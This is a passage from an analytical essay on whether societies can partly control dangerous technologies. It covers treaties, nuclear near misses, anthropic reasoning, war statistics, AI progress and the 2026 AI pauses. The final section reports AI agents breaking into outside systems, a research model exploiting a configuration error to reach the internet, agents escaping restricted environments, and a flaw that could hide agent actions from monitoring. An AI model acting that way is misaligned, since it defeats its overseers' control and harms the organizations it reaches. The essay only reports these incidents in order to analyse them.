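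| Biological weapons | Any state with a modern drug industry | Very poor | Low for most states | Almost 20 years to expose the Soviet breach |
| Heritable gene editing | Thousands of laboratories and clinics | Poor until a child is born | Low so far | 3 years, from the CRISPR editing technique to the summit statement |
| Mirror life | A few specialized laboratories | Probably good for now | Low so far | None, since the warning came first |
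| Ozone-depleting gases | A small number of producers | Very good | Low once substitutes existed | 13 years, from the warning to the protocol |

How much people had to give up seems to best explain whether restraint held. It held where they gave up little, even with thousands of possible violators, and broke where a government thought its survival was at stake. How easily compliance can be verified determines how long a breach lasts. CFC-11 emissions rose for about six years before scientists reported them, compared with almost two decades for the Soviet programme. Six cases are too few to settle the matter, though, and they are famous partly because each was a striking success or failure.

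The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* separates two things that good regulation needs, knowledge of the risk and the power to act on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, had argued that the two rarely coincide, because people understand a technology's harms only after it has spread, and by then it has powerful defenders. The article finds that this tension is real but that societies have often managed it. Regulators do well with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, since even a radical invention obeys ordinary chemistry. Control often arrives late and then catches up, as it did with car pollution.

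Civilian nuclear power shows that control can succeed even with incomplete knowledge. Engineers could not calculate every route to a reactor accident, but they could build in several layers of protection, and only a small number of skilled organizations ran the plants. The 1986 Chernobyl accident soon killed roughly 35 people, and the article cites a projection of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Air pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. By these figures, replacing those coal plants with nuclear power would have saved lives even if it had led to three accidents like Chernobyl every year.

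The article also finds that societies manage the risks of scientific research better than most other risks, which is hopeful for mirror life because it would have to begin in a laboratory. It lists diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to control, which is less hopeful for agreements on AI. Letting control catch up is a success, according to the article, only if natural systems can tolerate the delay without a sudden or irreversible collapse. Almost every case in the table allowed for such a delay. People discovered the Soviet breach twenty years late, and the ozone hole after it had opened, and could still do something about them.

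The lags show no clear trend. The shortest are the most recent, but they involve dangers that scientists foresaw, from technologies that nobody yet had much reason to defend. They are still evidence that institutions can sometimes act in time, because a community that looks ahead can begin its response before the danger exists.

### Two near misses

The record includes accidents as well as successful treaties, and an accident can start a catastrophe that nobody chose. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One of them went through most of its arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in a secret 1969 memorandum and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion of several megatons. He thought it credible that an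 electrical short during the break-up could have defeated the switch. A detonation would have been a national disaster, but not the end of civilization unless someone in Washington had mistaken it for an attack.

On 9 November 1979, American screens showed a large Soviet missile strike because simulated data had got into the live warning system. Officers checked satellites and radars, which showed nothing, and judged it a false alarm within minutes, but fighters had already taken off. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote in a memorandum afterwards that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. In a 1980 report to the Senate, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 alarms over eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack might be under way.

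The 1979 incident is partly evidence that the precautions worked, because independent sensors contradicted the false signal, as their designers intended. At Goldsboro, only one component prevented a nuclear detonation. The Air Force also learned faster from the 1979 incident, after which it moved its testing to a separate facility so that simulated data could not enter the live system again. After Goldsboro, bombers kept flying routine patrols with nuclear weapons for seven years, until another crash, in Greenland in 1968, ended the patrols.

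We can't calculate a hazard rate from near misses without knowing how likely each one was to lead to nuclear war. With the Senate figure of about 98 serious alarms a year, a one-in-ten-thousand chance per alarm gives a risk of about 1% a year, while a one-in-a-million chance gives about 0.01%. Nobody knows which is closer, and the chance surely varied with the political situation. An alarm during the Cuban missile crisis would have been much more dangerous than the same alarm on a quiet day.

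### What survival proves

People disagree about how much to infer from civilization's survival. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argue that *observation selection* distorts the record, because people can only look back on a past in which humans survived, however likely extinction was.

Let $P$ be the chance that some catastrophe happens over a period, and $Q$ the chance that humanity survives if it does. Among the histories that still contain people at the end, the share in which the catastrophe happened is

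$$\frac{PQ}{PQ+1-P}.$$

If the catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening ($P$) and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it ($Q$), only 9% of the surviving histories contain it, so people who estimated the danger from their own past without correcting for this would badly underestimate it. As $Q$ approaches zero, so does this share, for any $P$ below 1. Ćirković and colleagues applied this mainly to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions, where scientists estimate the risk from the geological record.

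In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas rejects the argument that observers' inability to see their own extinction biases their estimates in the way that studying only surviving companies biases an investor's. A story the philosopher John Leslie told for a different purpose shows why someone might doubt the bias. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but his survival is still evidence about whether they meant to kill him. Similarly, survival is more likely if the hazard is low, so it ought to count as evidence for a low hazard.

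The prisoner's case closely resembles the period since 1945, because many people who were alive in 1945 are still alive. A woman born in 1940 could have wondered in 1950 whether Russell was right, and become less worried as the decades passed. It would be odd if her grandson, who has read the same history, had to draw a different conclusion just because he was born in 1995. Asteroids that struck before humans existed are a harder case, because no observer was waiting to see what would happen.

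Another reply is that selection occurs but a second effect cancels it. Under what Bostrom calls the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is evidence that many observers exist. Safer worlds have more observers, so the assumption gives them extra weight, which exactly offsets the shadow in the simple model. Many philosophers, including Bostrom, reject the assumption because it also seems to make a universe with a trillion times as many observers a trillion times as probable, before we consider any astronomical evidence.

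The dispute matters less for partial control than it might seem. The table shows how strongly 81 years of survival favour a hazard rate of 0.01% a year over a higher one, if survival counts as ordinary evidence. If selection made survival worthless as evidence, every entry in the last column would be 1 to 1.

| Yearly hazard rate | Chance of surviving from 1945 to 2026 | Support for 0.01% over this rate |
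|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | about 5,000 to 1 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 63 to 1 |
| 1% | 44% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 |

The two views differ enormously about a rate of 5% or 10% and hardly at all about 0.1%.

Selection effects are also weak for nuclear war, the danger people feared most after 1945. Such a war would probably have left many survivors, including some who would write about it. If a war had a 50% chance of happening and a 90% chance of leaving people to record it, 47% of the possible histories that left people to record them would include one. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence that the yearly chance was not very high, and Bostrom's remark that humanity has "just been lucky" goes further than the record supports.

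However, that evidence applies only to the technologies people had at the time. For most of those 81 years, nobody could order synthetic DNA online or seriously consider building a mirror bacterium, so we can infer very little from our survival about how dangerous those abilities are.

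## Statistics on the damage from errors and the pace of change

The case against partial control claims that progress raises the damage one error or attack can do, and that progress is speeding up. Long-run statistics can test both claims. Figures on deaths from natural disasters seem at first to contradict the claim about damage. Gresser (2023), in *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century*, reports that natural disasters killed an average of 524,000 people a year in the 1920s, 99,000 in the 1970s and 13,000 in the early 2020s. World population quadrupled over the same period, so the yearly death rate fell from about 26 per 100,000 people to about 0.16. Our World in Data's *Natural Disasters* attributes the decline to early warning systems, better infrastructure, more productive farming and coordinated responses. The true decline may be even larger, because records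 from before 2000 are often incomplete (Sustainability by Numbers, *How many people died in disasters in 2024?*).

The earthquake in Turkey and Syria in February 2023 alone still killed more than 50,000 people, about four times Gresser's yearly average for the decade. EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire*, the yearly report of an international disaster database, counts 16,607 deaths in 358 disasters in 2025. TerraDaily reports that heatwaves have become deadlier, although extreme weather as a whole kills fewer people than it did. Because earthquakes and storms are not human errors, these numbers mainly reflect how much technology has improved defence against disasters.

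Industrial accidents bear more directly on the claim, and routine deaths from them have also fallen. About 38 American workers a day died on the job in 1970 and about 15 a day in 2023, although the workforce had roughly doubled. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected death toll is zero, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. After the 2011 reactor failures at Fukushima, the projected radiation deaths also round to zero, but the evacuation killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people.

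The worst accidents have each killed more than a thousand people. The deadliest mining disaster, at Benxihu in China in 1942, killed 1,549. In 1975 the failure of the Banqiao dam and others near it, also in China, drowned at least 26,000 people, and some estimates that include deaths from hunger and disease exceed 200,000. A gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984. In 2023 two dams above Derna, in Libya, collapsed during a storm, and the flood killed several thousand people.

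Errors in biology may already have done much more damage. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 killed an estimated 700,000 people. It closely resembled strains from about 1950, which suggests that it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Scientists still dispute whether it began with a laboratory accident. If it did, that accident was the deadliest error in history. Whether the worst error has become much more damaging therefore depends partly on how the pandemic began.

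### How the average can fall while the worst case rises

Average harm and the worst possible harm can move in opposite directions. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in an earlier world ordinary accidents kill 500,000 people a year, and there is a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10 million. In a later world, ordinary accidents kill only 15,000 people a year, but some new technology could kill 4 billion.

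| World | Ordinary deaths per year | Deaths in the worst event | Yearly chance of it | True average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 500,000 | 10 million | 1% | 600,000 |
| Later, if the chance is tiny | 15,000 | 4 billion | 0.001% | 55,000 |
| Later, if the chance is small | 15,000 | 4 billion | 0.1% | 4,015,000 |

If the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.001%, average harm has fallen by about 90%, while the worst event has become 400 times as deadly. If the chance is 0.1%, average harm has risen almost sevenfold. But people in the later world could hardly tell which chance they faced, because in both cases they would probably go eighty years without the disaster and see deaths from accidents fall by 97%.

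Falling death tolls are good evidence that people have become better at handling familiar dangers, which is an achievement of partial control. But they provide very little evidence about a danger that has never occurred.

### War and its heavy tail

War offers a longer record of deliberate destruction. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that a person's chance of dying violently has fallen greatly over the centuries. Scholars often call the decades since 1945 the "long peace" because the great powers have not fought one another directly on the scale of the world wars.

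Recent years have been worse. *UCDP* (2026), from Uppsala University's leading project on counting armed conflicts, recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, including eight between states. Both numbers are the highest since its data begin in 1946, although there were far fewer states then. About 244,600 people died in organized violence in 2025, or roughly 3 per 100,000. The yearly rate during the Second World War was more than 500 per 100,000, so the 2025 toll does not refute Pinker's argument.

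The statistical dispute is about whether the long peace makes another enormous war less likely. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 wars and mass killings since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning events far larger than the typical one are not very rare. The tail is so heavy that an ordinary statistical fit gives an infinite average number of deaths. Deaths can't exceed the world population, so Cirillo and Taleb included that limit in their calculation. They estimated that the true average for large conflicts is about twice the recorded average.

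Wars that killed at least 5 million people began about 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. A few decades without such a war are therefore weak evidence of lasting change. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that their data neither support nor contradict a structural decline in the violence of war.

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of humanity. One estimate in their data is that China's Three Kingdoms wars killed 38 million people in the third century, or 19% of everyone then alive. If that is roughly right, war and famine came close to the threshold or crossed it without modern weapons. But estimates for ancient China rest partly on tax censuses, which can miss people when surveyors have fled or died, so they may overstate the deaths. The fighting also lasted for decades, which makes it a very different kind of danger from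 a modern technology that could kill the same share of humanity in a month.

### How long the peace must last

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used a smaller and more reliable set of data, the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war exceeds a given size $x$ is roughly proportional to

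$$x^{-0.53}.$$

A war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare. New wars began at random times, on average every 1.9 years.

Clauset called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of wars by deaths. A large war began every 2.7 years on average from 1914 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether chance could explain the drop, he simulated histories that kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one from 1940 to 2003.

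By this test, the long peace would have to last about another hundred years from 2003 to count as a trend at the usual level of statistical significance. Even if no large wars occurred, it would reach that level only a few decades sooner. Clauset told Nautilus, a science magazine, that a model that also included who fought, where and why might shorten the wait. The war between Russia and Ukraine has already passed his threshold for a large war, with at least 94,700 deaths in 2025 alone, but one large war in two decades is still consistent with the long peace.

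Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of battle deaths instead of only the largest wars, and found that the distribution most likely changed for the better in 1950. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, estimated the number and dates of any changes from the data, and found changes in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950, and in 1994. The two world wars fall between the 1910 and 1950 changes, so the result is as consistent with a return to normal after an exceptionally violent period as with a new age of peace.

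The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Clauset accepts that the pattern of wars may have changed after 1945 and says only that the change cannot have been dramatic. The record for most wars could have improved moderately while the risk of a gigantic one stayed almost the same. The argument about partial control depends on the gigantic wars, for which there are hardly any data.

Measuring deaths as a share of the population makes a decline easier to find. Clauset objects that population has grown so much in two centuries that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to fall. He adds that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. His objection is fair if the aim is to understand what causes wars, but the share of humanity that dies is more relevant to the survival of civilization.

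Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. A very bold extrapolation of his power law, far beyond any recorded war, gives a chance of roughly 6% per century, or 0.06% a year, of a war that kills 1.2 billion people, about 15% of humanity. The law could fail at that size because governments stop fighting first, or because nuclear weapons make escalation far easier than in 1823. But the model assumes that war is not becoming more dangerous, and even at 0.06% a year civilization would have only a 55% chance of lasting a thousand years.

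*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Fighting was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier as to subside by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, whereas wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. This contrast is uncertain because the sample includes only 22 conflicts between states. Still, it makes the rise from two such conflicts in 2023 to eight in 2025 more worrying than their present death tolls, because each one could escalate.

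### Whether progress was speeding up before AI

Von Neumann worried about acceleration in 1955, but economists have since found it hard to detect. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured *research productivity*, the growth that a given research effort produces. Engineers long doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years (Moore's law), but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

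Technology still advanced, because the number of researchers rose enough to compensate. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for more than a century. The fast-growing research workforce seems to have produced steady rather than accelerating growth.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) supports the same conclusion. It measures a paper's disruptiveness by whether later researchers who cite the paper also cite the older work it built on. If they don't, the paper has presumably made the older work obsolete. By this measure, the average disruptiveness of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. Holst and colleagues (2024) replied that much of the fall comes from faulty records in which older papers appear to have no references. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents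 stayed about the same. A single black ball would be enough to cause the catastrophe Bostrom describes, so the number of rare breakthroughs matters more here than average disruptiveness.

Averages also hide fast-moving fields. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, halving roughly every fourteen months. Cheap sequencing makes it easier both to detect pandemics and to study pathogens, so its price doesn't measure danger. The drop in price still shows that a dangerous field could speed up without much effect on national income.

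### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably break this pattern by driving a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The work that AI systems can do grows far faster, because developers use more computing power, find more efficient training methods and get more out of each trained model. They estimated in early 2025 that together these improvements were equivalent to increasing the computing power for training more than thirtyfold a year.

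A hypothetical example shows how AI's effect on total research could be sudden, with little warning for people who watch only the total. Suppose AI now contributes 1% as much research as people do, human effort stays constant, and AI's contribution grows tenfold each year. Total research rises by only about 9% in the first year. After two years it has doubled, and after three it is eleven times the human level.

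Falling research productivity makes it harder to fit a century of progress into a decade but does not rule it out. At the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, each further step after a century of progress takes about 200 times as much research as a step does today. Taking the steps ten times as fast multiplies the effort by another ten, so by the end of the decade research effort would have to be about 2,000 times today's. In the example, AI would supply that much in a little over five years if its growth could continue that long, but shortages of chips, electricity or money could stop that growth first.

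The more serious objection is that AI cannot speed up some steps of research, such as growing cells or watching patients. If these steps take up a share $b$ of the time it takes to develop a technology, overall progress can accelerate by at most a factor of $1/b$. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires $b$ to be no more than 10%. If $b$ is 20%, the limit is fivefold. Better planning and more experiments in parallel could lower $b$. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to accelerate less in drug development and particle physics than in mathematics, computer science and computational biology.

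Quantum computers might relieve part of this bottleneck. Schiffer (2022), in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, argues that they could replace some slow experiments by simulating chemical reactions that ordinary computers cannot. He thinks this would raise existential risk unless governance also improved. He cites an extrapolation that gives a 50% chance of a large enough machine in the 2040s, which may be too late to matter if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about AI.

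The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventions change the world only as fast as people and organizations adopt them, which usually takes decades. This is a strong argument against forecasts of sudden economic growth but a weaker one against fears of catastrophe, because a weapon needs only one user, while a defence has to reach most of the people at risk.

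### What measurements of AI show

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4, from 2023, managed tasks of about three and a half minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, managed about three and a half hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. Other groups later estimated a doubling time closer to four months.

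These tasks mostly involve software and have clear criteria for success, unlike much real research. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for many jobs. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into a single score. Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles it, found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 update puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So AI progress seems to have sped up once and then continued at a steady rate. The points have no natural unit, and nobody can say how many correspond to a new vaccine or weapon.

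Evidence that AI speeds up AI development is more directly relevant to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Still, it found no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. This is consistent with the bottleneck objection, since a company can hand over a quarter of its work and speed up only modestly if the remaining work takes most of the time. But six months is a short trial, and a gain smaller than a doubling, such as 50%, would still be important.

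AI capability is only one part of technological progress. A model's ability to do two days of programming does not by itself shorten clinical trials or build factories. The measurements show that one important input to research is improving very quickly, but not yet that technology in general is advancing faster.

### How much changes while institutions respond

Even a steady pace of change can be too fast for institutions that respond slowly. Part of the delay comes from Collingridge's dilemma, in which people learn what harm a technology does only after it has gained powerful defenders. The response lag therefore includes the time to discover a harm and the time to overcome those defenders' resistance.

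Uncertainty can prolong the delay even after warning signs appear. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters' argument that nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and that the people who profit from fishing press officials to resolve the doubt by allowing a larger catch. Developers of a profitable new technology have the same incentive to favour reassuring estimates.

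Harm doesn't necessarily become visible sooner when a technology is adopted faster. Asbestos takes decades to cause cancer, however many people breathe it. If a product spreads five times as fast and its harm still takes twenty years to appear, many more people will have been exposed by then and more businesses will depend on it.

If destructive capacity doubles every $D$ years and a response takes $L$ years, then during the response it grows by a factor of

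$$2^{L/D}.$$

| Response lag | Doubling every 20 years | Doubling every 5 years | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.04 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 1.2 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 10 years | 1.4 | 4 | 32 |
| 25 years | 2.4 | 32 | about 5,800 |

A ten-year response is tolerable if capacity doubles every twenty years, since the danger will then be only 1.4 times as large as the one the rules were written for. If capacity doubles every two years, the danger will be 32 times as large. This factor depends only on the ratio of the response time $L$ to the doubling time $D$, so steady exponential growth does not make the problem worse over time.

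Nobody has measured $D$ for destructive capacity in general, and nuclear weapons show why it is risky to assume that any one value will last. The largest explosive yield grew about a thousandfold between Hiroshima in 1945 and Castle Bravo in 1954. On that trend, it would have grown more than a thousandfold again by the test ban of 1963. But the largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet device in 1961, was only a little over three times as powerful as Bravo. More accurate missiles had made bigger bombs less useful. The danger still kept growing, because the number of warheads rose until 1986.

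For the same reason, the doubling times of AI measurements are not a substitute for $D$. A measurement that doubled every four months for ten years would grow by a factor of about a billion, but nobody has shown that a model that handles tasks twice as long can do twice as much damage.

### Whether institutions could speed up too

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the lag by imagining the past century compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. Some of the lag is time people need to think, and a rushed decision may be worse than a late one.

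Delays can also come from required waiting periods more than from time spent thinking. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this was partly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. But the same case shows that institutions can move much faster when they have to. Regulators authorized the vaccine within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, whereas the fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Governments paid for factories before they knew the vaccines would work, and companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run in sequence.

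Treaties can also save time by settling procedures in advance. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on gases the treaty already covers, without every country having to ratify the change. Similar rules for AI or biology could allow inspectors to impose new limits as soon as a test detected a dangerous capability. These rules would work much better for dangers that negotiators could define beforehand than for the unfamiliar inventions that worry Bostrom.

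AI might shorten some lags. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that, before the fastest changes arrive, people build tools to help with forecasting, negotiation and decision-making, and remove rules that needlessly prevent governments from using AI. A system that read every laboratory report could detect harms sooner. It would do less to speed up trust between rival governments, especially if each suspected that the other's system gave biased advice. Institutions, like research, can move only as fast as their slowest stage, which in arms control has usually been reaching agreement rather than analysis.

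## Attempts to slow AI development in 2025 and 2026

AI is a hard test for partial control because the technology moves quickly and its leading developers compete. During 2026, some of those companies paused part of their work, and several of their leaders called for rules to slow everyone down. They were responding to a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside organizations' computer systems. By 19 August, the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the field resembled a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

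### Pauses by single companies

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it decided it would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy is reasonable for a company that expects its rivals to continue regardless, but it removes the promise when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety.

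Anthropic held back one model, Mythos, from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches.

OpenAI paused training twice. In August it said it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that on 1 October OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break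 out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By late November, however, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and a second model, Sol 6.2, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI #196*.

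On 30 November Anthropic also announced that it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, put the delay at six weeks or more and said that no incident had caused it, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic wanted to align the model better and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, but continued smaller-scale research.

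Rivals did not wait for the companies that paused, and kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. While Anthropic delayed its own pretraining, Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about a month, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The companies that paused also kept releasing products. OpenAI presented a new personal assistant on 29 September, with training still suspended, and Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November. A delay in training affects products only months later, so these releases do not prove that the pauses had no effect.

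Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is much less substantial relative to the pace of the technology. If the length of tasks models can handle doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of the doubling time.

### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to begin. However, the company's stock-market prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something.

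Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, and infers that investors did not see the delay as a drawback. The rise is weak evidence because investors could have read about the delay in the prospectus five weeks earlier, and index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

In a pilot review with limited access, two outside AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

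We can't know how quickly these companies would have moved without their pauses. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that is short of chips may give up less by pausing one use of them, because it can use them for something else. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it does not know what standards its rivals follow.

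### The pacing letter and Amodei's three steps

The first joint attempt came in July, when more than 1,100 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief (2026). The nonbinding letter called for preparations to slow down if necessary, as thezvi explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Days earlier, nearly every major technology company except Anthropic had signed a letter urging the government to protect open-source AI. Pacing is harder with open models because a developer cannot take back a model that other people have downloaded.

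In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and this *recursive self-improvement* might outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the summer's worst incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The second reason is a forecast by one well-informed person with a large commercial interest in the subject.

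Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when an open letter first proposed one, because the models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. He now thinks that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk. This fits Acemoglu and Lensman's argument that delay is valuable when people use it to learn. His plan has three steps:

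1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

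Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei says that parts of the second step are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff, according to Siddiqui. He agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Altman said the shift toward safety would be worth the sacrifice, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He also said that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls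 For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive of a joint slowdown. He implied that the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He holds that each company can judge for itself, which works only if even the least cautious company judges well.

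None of the three accepted a specific limit on speed. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy but need not give up any of its lead. Barrett's models of treaties would predict this pattern, in which measures that require little attract the most support.

Critics also say slowing the largest developers could entrench them just as smaller firms are trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. This is a good objection to a freeze on all developers, because such a freeze would preserve the existing ranking. It is a weaker objection to a pause by the leaders alone, which gives smaller firms more time to catch up.

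### A speed limit on self-improvement

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and broader pacing. According to UA.News, developers would have to assess the risks before each new round of training and before using a model internally, and a regulator could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

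The speed limit, the most original part, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

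The waiting period matters more as AI gets faster at research. Suppose each model helps to build the next, and the work takes six months. A 90-day wait would then lengthen each generation to about nine months at most. If AI cut the work to a few days, the same wait would limit development to about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Anthropic's present rule is therefore too short to restrain runaway development, though it tests whether a company can work under such a limit. The rule also depends on Anthropic's own judgement of which research counts as safety work.

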